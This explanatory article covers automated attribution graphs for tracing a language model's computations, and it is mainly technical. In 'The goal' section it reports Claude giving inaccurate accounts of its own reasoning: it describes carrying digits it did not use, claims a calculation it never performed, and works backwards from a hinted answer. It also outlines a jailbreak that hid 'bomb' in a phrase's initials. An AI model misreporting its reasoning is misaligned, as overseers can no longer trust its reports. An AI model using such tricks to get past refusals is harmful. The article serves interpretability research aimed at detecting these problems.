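# Automated attribution graphs: mapping what a language model computes during one conversation

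## Features, circuits and the goal of tracing a conversation

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce one piece of its output. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what each part of a trained neural network computes, whereas most testing only measures how the network behaves. The field exists because a language model's procedures come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The developers understand the resulting procedures hardly better than anyone else does. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the current form of the method in March 2025. Software draws the graph, and specialists then interpret it, usually for a single short prompt. Several groups have since tried to automate the interpretation as well,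 and their larger aim is to produce a readable account of what a model computed during a whole conversation.

### One prompt on its way through a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its introductory example because the answer seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, Austin. But the model might instead have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training text, without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Both routes produce the same word, so we can't tell from the output alone which one the model took.

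The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream works like a running total that each of the model's layers reads and adds to.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is". That word alone has no connection with Texas or capitals, so attention must bring information over from "Dallas" and "capital". The MLP then works on one position at a time, using many simple units called neurons. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an online essay, describes the MLP's work as lookup, transformation and refinement of what the position already holds. Supplying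 "Texas" where the stream holds "Dallas" and "state" would be a lookup.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token it could write next, and turns these scores into probabilities. "Austin" has the highest probability, and the model adds it to the text and runs again for the next token.

### Why single neurons looked like poor units

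Anyone who runs the model can record every one of these numbers. What they lack is a key to what the numbers stand for.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that between 2014 and 2020 researchers found individual neurons in image-recognition models that responded to cars or to wheels. They could also trace how the car neuron combined signals from wheel neurons, active below the body of the car, with other visual signals. When Amodei's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found some neurons that were just as clear, but the vast majority were, in his words, "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

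The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic's researchers published in September 2022 in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, explores this hypothesis. On this view, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. A 2026 guide to interpretability terms on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple example: neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, and 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million pairs. The patterns become ambiguous when concepts occur together. If cat and chair come up at once, all three neurons are active, and the pattern also contains bread. The scheme therefore works only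 when few concepts are active together, which is true of most text, since a sentence about Dallas, for example, rarely involves bread.

That sparsity also suggested a remedy, the sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a very large set of units, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given input. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these units, which researchers call features, should mostly stand for one recognisable concept each. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million are probably a small fraction of the total. Features also affect the model's output. When Anthropic's researchers amplified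 a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

Enthusiasm for features has since cooled. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams were extracting different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. In 2026 some researchers went further and argued that neurons are interpretable after all. Features can still be useful for tracing, though, because Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that they could make out a good deal of structure even with imperfect labels.

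### Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of the features active on the Dallas prompt might include Dallas, Texas, capital and Austin, but it would not show whether the Texas feature helped produce the answer. A circuit includes these connections. It is a set of units, together with their influences on one another, that produces a behaviour. In *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, Anthropic researcher Josh Batson described circuits as the way features feed into each other to take in the input, process it and produce the output. A circuit can recur across many prompts. Amodei describes a "located within" circuit through which the Dallas feature activates the Texas feature, and the same circuit presumably works for other cities.

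An attribution graph records a model's computation for one prompt at one position in the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt, the logits of likely next tokens, and error nodes, which represent the parts of the model's activity that the features fail to reproduce. An edge gives the size of one node's direct effect on another. To obtain these edges, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder computes nearly the same output as an MLP layer from a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the model's activity at one point in the model. With transcoders, researchers can trace effects from one feature to the next without going through polysemantic neurons. The method keeps the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt. Software then prunes nodes and edges with little influence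 on the output.

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features in the graph into supernodes, groups that play the same role. One chain ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", a group of features that raise the score of the token "Austin". Another ran from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph describes a model with substitute parts, so it yields only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers tested these hypotheses on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features also weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features found with a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence would not explain that result, although Lindsey and colleagues also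 found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route.

### Finding a circuit and explaining it

"Automated" can mean that a program finds the small part of a network that matters for an output, or that it explains that part by stating in words what each node represents and what the nodes do together. Nearly all the progress up to the spring of 2025 was in finding the relevant part.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, traced a car detector and similar circuits in a vision model by hand, inspecting neurons and the weights between them. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in language models with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It removes connections between a model's MLP layers and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) one at a time, and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output.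 Ameisen and colleagues object that components this large do many unrelated things across different texts, which limits what anyone can learn from a circuit built from them.

Two groups moved to finer units in 2024. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits through transcoder features, while Samuel Marks and colleagues built "sparse feature circuits" from sparse autoencoder features. Anthropic's March 2025 graphs keep the core logic of Dunefsky's procedure and extend it to cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

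Two months later, Anthropic made the method available on the web. According to its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), visitors to the website Neuronpedia can enter a prompt and obtain an attribution graph, and researchers had already used the tools on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Visitors still have to annotate the graph themselves. The release included some graphs that Anthropic's researchers had computed but not yet analysed, which suggests that analysis was the bottleneck. Anthropic invited others to look for interesting circuits in these graphs.

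Explaining graphs lagged behind partly because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The work also requires judgement. Ameisen and colleagues had a program that drafted labels for features, but they generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to form supernodes with clustering algorithms, but no algorithm covered all the groupings they needed, because the right grouping depends on the prompt. In one example, the model has to complete an acronym for a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers grouped them because all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with a D.

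Amodei wrote that same spring that a small number of circuits had been found, still "through a manual process", and that automation was under way. Researchers were already using language models informally to help. Batson recalled on *What's Your Problem?* that he could make no sense of the training texts on which one arithmetic feature was active, so he gave them to Claude to find out what they were.

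### The goal

A chatbot will explain its own answer on request, but the explanation can be wrong. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a summary for lay readers, reports that the researchers found parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. Batson concluded on the podcast that further questioning cannot solve this problem, since every further answer would need checking too. The check has to come from inside the model. He said, "Our first order goal is getting this accounting of what's going on".

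For a conversation, such an accounting would be a readable description, available on demand, of what the model computed to produce its replies. Batson's story of a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into something it should refuse, suggests what it might contain. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word and began to comply, and up to that point its features for bombs were inactive. Then a feature for responding to harmful requests became active at about seven percent of its strength in a clear case. It grew stronger as the reply went on, until Claude broke off and declined. The transcript shows that Claude started to answer and then stopped, but not how its features changed.

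Few published statements set this goal for every conversation, and the clearest is second-hand. *Interpretability*, an online summary of a recorded discussion between Batson, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, attributes to Lindsey the aim that "every interaction you have with the model can be under the microscope", though the wording may not be exactly his. The summary also gives the microscope's success rate as about twenty percent, close to the quarter of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight.

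Amodei's "MRI for AI" would be a check-up of a whole model that reveals, with high probability, problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He would bet on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic's goal is interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a check-up could succeed without explaining any particular reply, whereas an account of a conversation has to explain the reply one user received to whatever prompt they wrote.

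The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer is a source of evidence that takes less work to obtain. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there are good reasons to expect this text to be informative, and described the situation as "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile". The text may not match what the model computed. In one case from Anthropic, Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily do, and it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

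Tracing can expose such a mismatch, but so far only at a small scale. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. The written reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words. To trace reasoning of that length, the company wrote, it would have to improve both the method and, "perhaps with AI assistance", how people interpret the results.

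## How an attribution graph is computed

A program can compute the graph for the Dallas prompt before anyone has worked out what any of the features mean. It needs the model, the prompt and a transcoder already trained for that model. Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute but is done only once per model. The program repeats the remaining steps for every prompt and every output token that someone wants to explain.

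### Training the cross-layer transcoder

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues use has as many layers as the model it stands in for, and each layer has its own features. A feature has an encoder, which is a list of numbers as long as the residual stream. The program multiplies each number in the stream by the matching number in the encoder and adds up the products. The sum is the feature's pre-activation, and it is large when the stream contains the pattern stored in the encoder. A function called JumpReLU then turns the pre-activation into the feature's activation. Below a threshold the activation is zero, and above it the activation equals the pre-activation. For all the features of layer ℓ together:

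a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E(ℓ) contains the encoders of that layer's features, and a(ℓ) is the list of those features' activations.

A feature also has decoders, one for its own layer and one for every later layer. A decoder is the list of numbers that an active feature contributes to the MLP output of one layer, scaled by the feature's activation. In a model with 20 layers, a feature at layer 5 therefore has 16 decoders. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all features at that layer and below:

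ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

For example, D(2→ℓ) holds the decoders through which layer-2 features write to layer ℓ. The extra decoders make the CLT much larger, but they often let one feature replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers, which shortens the graph.

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the true MLP output y(ℓ) and the reconstruction ŷ(ℓ), added up over all layers. The other is a sparsity penalty, added up over all features:

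λ × tanh( c × ‖d‖ × a )

In this expression, a is the feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoders, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so any active feature is penalized, but the penalty grows little once the activation is large. Without the decoder length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder to match, without changing the output.

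The two terms conflict because a CLT with more active features can reconstruct more but produces a graph that is harder to read. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 percent. A CLT with 10 million features did better on an 18-layer research model, with an error of about 11.5 percent and 88 active features per token. Both CLTs fail to reconstruct a sizeable part of the MLPs' output, which the later steps have to account for.

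Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it would take outsiders to train a CLT for each of two open Google models. Training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version, using three times as much text, would take about 3,844 hours.

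### Rewriting the model for one prompt

If a CLT replaces a model's MLP layers, the resulting substitute model is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer from the original. An error at an early layer changes what all later layers receive, so on the Dallas prompt the substitute might not produce "Austin" at all. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute built with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

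They therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. The program runs the original model on the prompt and records its internal activity. At every layer and token position, it subtracts the CLT's reconstruction from the true MLP output and adds the difference back as a constant, called the error term. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and normalisation denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale.

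After these changes, every activation and logit matches the original model's exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is well trained. With a badly trained CLT, the error terms would supply nearly all of the output, and the match would still be exact. The match also doesn't show that the original model reaches "Austin" by the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

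What the construction does achieve is to make the interactions between features linear. An interaction is linear if doubling a source's activation doubles its contribution to the target, and if the contributions of several sources simply add up. In the original model, three things prevent this:

- Each MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so one source's effect depends on what else is arriving. In the replacement, CLT features take the place of the neurons, and the program draws its edges from one feature to the next without passing through an MLP.
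- An attention head computes its pattern from the contents of the residual stream. A change at "Dallas" could alter what the head moves to the last position and also how much of it. With the pattern held fixed, the head moves a constant share of whatever is at "Dallas", after multiplying it by a constant matrix.
- The normalisation denominator depends on the whole residual stream at a position, so strengthening one feature would weaken the effect of all the others there. A fixed denominator is just division by a constant.

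The only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature, so one feature's activation affects the next feature's pre-activation only through additions and multiplications by constants. The drawback is that the graph includes the information that attention moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but doesn't explain why attention moved it.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node, which represent tokens, features, error terms and logits. A token's node, called an embedding node, represents the list of numbers the model starts from at that position. A feature has a separate node at every position where it is active, so a feature that responds to both "capital" and "state" appears twice. Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and logit nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the program doesn't trace what produced the error.

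The weight of an edge is the activation of its source multiplied by a "virtual weight":

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The virtual weight w(s→t) is how much the target's pre-activation would rise if the source's activation rose by one and all other features stayed the same. If, for example, a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them would be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

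No such weight exists anywhere in the model's files, which is why it is virtual. It combines all the linear routes from the source's decoders to the target's encoder. Some of what the "Dallas" feature writes stays in the residual stream at "Dallas", where a feature at a later layer can read it. Attention heads carry some of it to later positions, and several heads can do so in turn. Each head multiplies what it carries by the recorded attention weight and by its own fixed matrix. With J standing for the combined effect of all these routes, the formula is:

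w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · e(t)

Here e(t) is the target's encoder and d(s,ℓ) is the source's decoder for layer ℓ. The sum runs over every layer before the target's layer that the source writes to.

The program uses a backward pass, because the number of routes multiplies from layer to layer and listing them one by one would take far too long. Training uses the same procedure to work out how an output depends on each earlier number in the network. The pass starts from the target's encoder and works down through the layers. The program blocks it at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, so only the linear routes remain. The block at the MLP outputs keeps each edge direct. If the pass continued through the MLPs, the effect that "Dallas" has on "Austin" through "Texas" would be counted again in the edge from "Dallas" to "Austin".

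*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that one such pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on a single target. The program repeats the pass for each feature and logit node, or for a selection of them.

The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation because the residual stream is a sum. In the local replacement model, every term in that sum, including what attention has brought over from earlier positions, can be traced to an embedding, a feature or an error node. The encoder takes a weighted sum of the stream, so each node contributes a separate amount to the pre-activation, and that amount is its edge. An active feature's activation equals its pre-activation, so the edges account for the whole activation. Edges from error nodes cover whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.

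Some edges are negative. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the features for basketball have positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative ones to the logit for "football".

### Influence on the output

The resulting graph is too big to read. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and according to Ameisen and colleagues, even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Finding the important part of the graph requires a measure of each node's importance that includes its indirect effects, not just its direct edge to the output, because a token like "Dallas" may affect the output mainly through features in between.

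The program first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value. It then divides each weight by the sum of the weights entering the same node, so that each edge gives the share of the node's total input that comes from one source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all paths from it to the logit.

A toy version of the Dallas graph, with invented numbers, is small enough to work out by hand. "Texas" gets 0.8 of its input from the token "Dallas" and 0.2 from an error node. "Say a capital" gets 0.75 from the token "capital" and 0.25 from another error node. The logit "Austin" gets 0.6 from "Texas", 0.3 from "say a capital" and 0.1 directly from the token "Dallas".

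| Source | Direct | Through "Texas" | Through "say a capital" | Influence on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | none | 0.58 |
| Token "capital" | none | none | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Both error nodes | none | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 0.195 |

The three influences add up to 1 because every path, followed backwards from "Austin", ends at a token or an error node. The direct edge from "Dallas" is 0.1, less than a fifth of the total influence of "Dallas". "Texas" and "say a capital" have influences of 0.6 and 0.3, which are not included in the sum because the paths that run through them are already counted in the table.

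For a real graph the program does the same thing with a matrix. Let A be the table of normalised edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A then holds the strengths of all one-step paths, A² (A multiplied by itself) those of all two-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B is the sum of all of them, and with I as the identity matrix it has a short formula:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

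The sum ends because edges only run from earlier steps of the computation to later ones, so no path can loop. In the toy graph, all powers of A above A² are zero. If the graph has several logit nodes, the program averages a node's influence on them, weighted by each token's probability.

Because influence is computed from absolute values, a feature that suppresses "Austin" gets the same influence as one that promotes it equally strongly, and two large inputs that cancel each other out both look important. Influence therefore measures how much a node matters, but readers have to check the signed edges to see whether it promotes or suppresses an output. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, but suppression would then disappear from the ranking. On a sample of 20 prompts, influence still predicted the effect of deleting a feature better than direct edges or activations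 did.

### Scoring and pruning the graph

The local replacement model always matches the original's output, so Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of that output comes through the features and how much through the error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to graphs of conversations, defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from tokens to logits, weighted by strength, that run entirely through features. In the toy graph, the paths that begin at "Dallas" and "capital" have a total strength of 0.58 + 0.225 = 0.805, which is the replacement score.

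The completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from tokens and features rather than errors. It is the average of each node's share of such input, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. In the toy graph, the shares are 1 for "Austin", 0.8 for "Texas" and 0.75 for "say a capital". If "Austin" has a weight of 1, "Texas" 0.6 and "say a capital" 0.3, the score is (1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75) / 1.9, or about 0.90.

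Completeness is more lenient than the replacement score because it counts a node's input from non-error nodes even when those nodes themselves depend partly on errors. The difference grows with the length of the chain. If five nodes in a row each get 10 percent of their input from errors, completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9⁵ of the influence, or about 59 percent, traces back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

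High scores mean that little of the influence comes from error nodes. The features may still be hard to understand, and the original model may use a different mechanism. The scores can also differ from reconstruction quality. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, one set of features scored higher than another on both measures, even though it reconstructed individual tokens slightly worse, with an error of 0.167 against 0.162.

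When a user selects and groups features, Neuronpedia shows scores with the same names for the resulting smaller graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that only grouped features count towards these scores. A score for a finished, labelled graph is therefore not comparable with one for the full graph.

The program then prunes the graph, first removing nodes and then edges. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to a chosen share of the total, 80 percent by default. With a threshold of 90 percent, the toy graph would keep "Texas", "Dallas", "say a capital" and "capital", which together account for 89.7 percent of the influence, and lose both error nodes. The program then recalculates influence on the remaining graph and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence.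 It keeps the strongest edges, up to 98 percent of the total. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

To measure what has been lost, they compute the completeness score again and treat every removed node as an error. They published the results for one acronym prompt at four thresholds:

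| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning reduces completeness only slightly at first. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default setting leaves 55 nodes, which a reader can feasibly interpret, but 30 percent of the weighted input to those nodes comes from errors or from pruned nodes.

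### The circuit-tracer library

Anyone with some programming experience can run all of these steps except training the transcoder using circuit-tracer, the open library behind Anthropic's May 2025 release. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It is now part of Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

The user names a model and a set of transcoders and types in a prompt. The library then builds the local replacement model, computes the edges, prunes the graph and opens it in an interactive viewer. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller number already makes up 95 percent of the probability. Decode Research's *Releases*, the library's change log, lists an option from February 2026 to trace back from the difference between two logits, for instance to find out what made the model prefer "Austin"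 to "Houston". The library can also change the activation of any feature and rerun the model.

Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the models Anthropic sells. When they suppressed "Texas" features and strengthened "California" ones, the most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", as it had in the original experiment. They still labelled the features in that graph by hand. Neuronpedia uses a language model to add descriptions of individual features.

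Which models the library can handle depends mostly on whether someone has trained transcoders for them. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). It lists ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, for the same Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models, for Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion. Version 0.5.0, from April 2026, added support for a set of transcoders for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Anyone can download the weights of all these models. Since January 2026 the library has also had a second, slower engine that accepts almost any such model, but the user still has to supply transcoders.

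According to the same change log, until January 2026 the library miscalculated the error nodes for one type of transcoder, with an additional direct connection from input to output. This made the error nodes and their outgoing edges too large. The bug affected graphs for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made with such transcoders, so the completeness and replacement scores from those graphs are probably too low.

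Memory was the first obstacle to computing attribution graphs on ordinary hardware, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for the small Gemma 2 and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. The free machines on Google Colab, an online programming service, can meet the 15-gigabyte minimum.

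Published running times vary widely with the model and the prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question about an image, using an adapted version of circuit-tracer, a Gemma 3 model and a limit of 7,500 feature nodes. Graphs built from the model's own neurons can be much faster to compute. In *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing attribution graphs automatically, four processors traced 10,000 short arithmetic prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six hours, or roughly nine seconds of processor time per prompt. The two figures give a sense of the range, but they can't be compared directly because the models, graph units (features or neurons) and types of input differ.

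Longer prompts take much more computation because the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and each feature needs its own backward pass. Doubling the prompt doubles both the number of passes and the number of positions each pass covers, and makes the table of edges four times as large. Ameisen and colleagues therefore have a second version of the algorithm that computes only part of the graph. It starts at the logits, picks the nodes with the most influence so far, computes their incoming edges, updates the influence scores and picks again, until it reaches a set number of nodes. It treats nodes it has not yet reached as errors. The library also limits the number of feature nodes, to 7,500 by default, so the graph covers a smaller share of the active features as long prompts get longer. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether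 code written by the small Gemma 2 is correct, raised the library's limit to 8,192 nodes and skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters.

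## How experts read a graph by hand, and what it costs

Even after pruning, a graph may have hundreds of nodes, and each feature is only an index number with a layer, a position and an activation. An analyst has to use this data to make a claim about the model, for example that it computed "Texas" before it wrote "Austin".

### Working back from the answer

Patel, Zhang and Hu note in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) that human tracers often start at the output and search backwards. On the Dallas prompt, an analyst would select the logit for "Austin", follow one of its strongest incoming edges back to a feature, and repeat the process from there until the path reaches the words of the prompt. Anthropic built an interactive viewer for this, in which the analyst can collect interesting nodes in a separate, smaller diagram. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use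 without the viewer, but warn that it takes some time to learn.

When the analyst opens a feature, the viewer shows snippets of text from public datasets and highlights the tokens on which the feature is active. The snippets range from those that activate the feature most to those that don't activate it at all. The weaker examples matter because a feature may have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is barely active. The viewer also lists the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers the most. This list is more useful for features in late layers, because those in early layers affect the output mainly through other features.

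Many features in early layers are easy to label because they respond to one particular word, as are many in late layers that promote one particular token. The features in between tend to be more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues say that an analyst may have to combine the snippets, the list of promoted tokens and the feature's neighbours in the graph to label them.

### The Dallas circuit, group by group

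The analyst has to decide a lot when grouping features, as the Dallas graph shows. For the "capital" group, Lindsey and colleagues started with four features that are most active on the exact word "capital". They added one that is also active on part of the Chinese word for a provincial capital, and another active on words for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish and Hindi. These features represent slightly different things, but on this prompt they all seem to contribute the idea of a capital.

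The "Texas" group contains features for various Texan contexts, but none specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature is for law and government in the state. Law is irrelevant to this prompt, so the researchers ignored that part of its meaning and kept the part about Texas.

One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on landmarks in central Texas. An analyst who read only the snippets might have put it with the Texas features. The researchers put it in "say Austin" because "Austin" is the token it promotes most strongly.

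They used different evidence for each of three features in the "say a capital" group:

- One promotes the names of various US state capitals, so its effect on the output identifies it.
- Another promotes national capitals, although it is most active on lists of US states and their capitals.
- The last promotes a seemingly unrelated set of tokens, but it is often active just before a text names a national capital such as Paris or Warsaw.

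Once the groups exist, the viewer adds up the edges between their members, and the analyst can see the two chains that meet at "Austin". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups each raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" group. An edge also runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The finished diagram leaves out a lot. For example, the researchers noticed a late-layer feature that lowers the score of "Austin" specifically when "Austin" is the likely next word. They often see such features in other graphs and suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why they are so common.

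Working backwards can also reveal a mechanism the analyst didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. But when they traced back from "rabbit", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "a powerful habit".

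### Testing the hypothesis

Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groups before testing them on the original model, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They then set one group at a time to minus two times its normal activation, a stronger change than switching the group off.

Without any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a 98 percent probability. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model gave "Albany" 34 percent and "Sacramento" 33 percent.

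The researchers repeated the swap of "Texas" for "California" with four other places. Each time, they took the new features from a parallel prompt and activated them at a chosen strength.

| Place in the parallel prompt | New features | Strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| The state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
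| The province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| The country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| The empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

These results are good evidence for a separate "Texas" step. For example, the model answered "Beijing" when given features from a prompt about Shanghai, so it was not just repeating a city from that prompt. The evidence is weaker for the last three rows, where the researchers had to amplify the new features much more. This suggests that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into this circuit.

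Part of the agreement between graph and test is automatic, though. The researchers hold the changed features at their new values up to a chosen layer, then let the model run normally. Up to that layer, the effects on other features must match the direct effects in the graph, because nothing else can change them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

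Ameisen and colleagues describe their own tests as very coarse. They usually change a whole group of features at once, check only whether the other groups become more or less active, try several layers, and report the one with the largest effect. These tests do not check the graph's much finer predictions about how each single feature affects every other.

### Why grouping takes judgement

The acronym case has the same structure as the Dallas one but needs different groups. The prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the 18-layer model completes it with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues found three paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and from there to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features detect that the text is inside an acronym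 that already has its N. When the researchers suppressed the features for one word, the features for its letter weakened too. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the group for "say DA_".

The features for the word "digital" form one group here because the word starts with D. On a prompt about cameras, they would probably belong with features for electronics. The right group also depends on the claim the analyst wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features that are active on similar texts, and at other times features that promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

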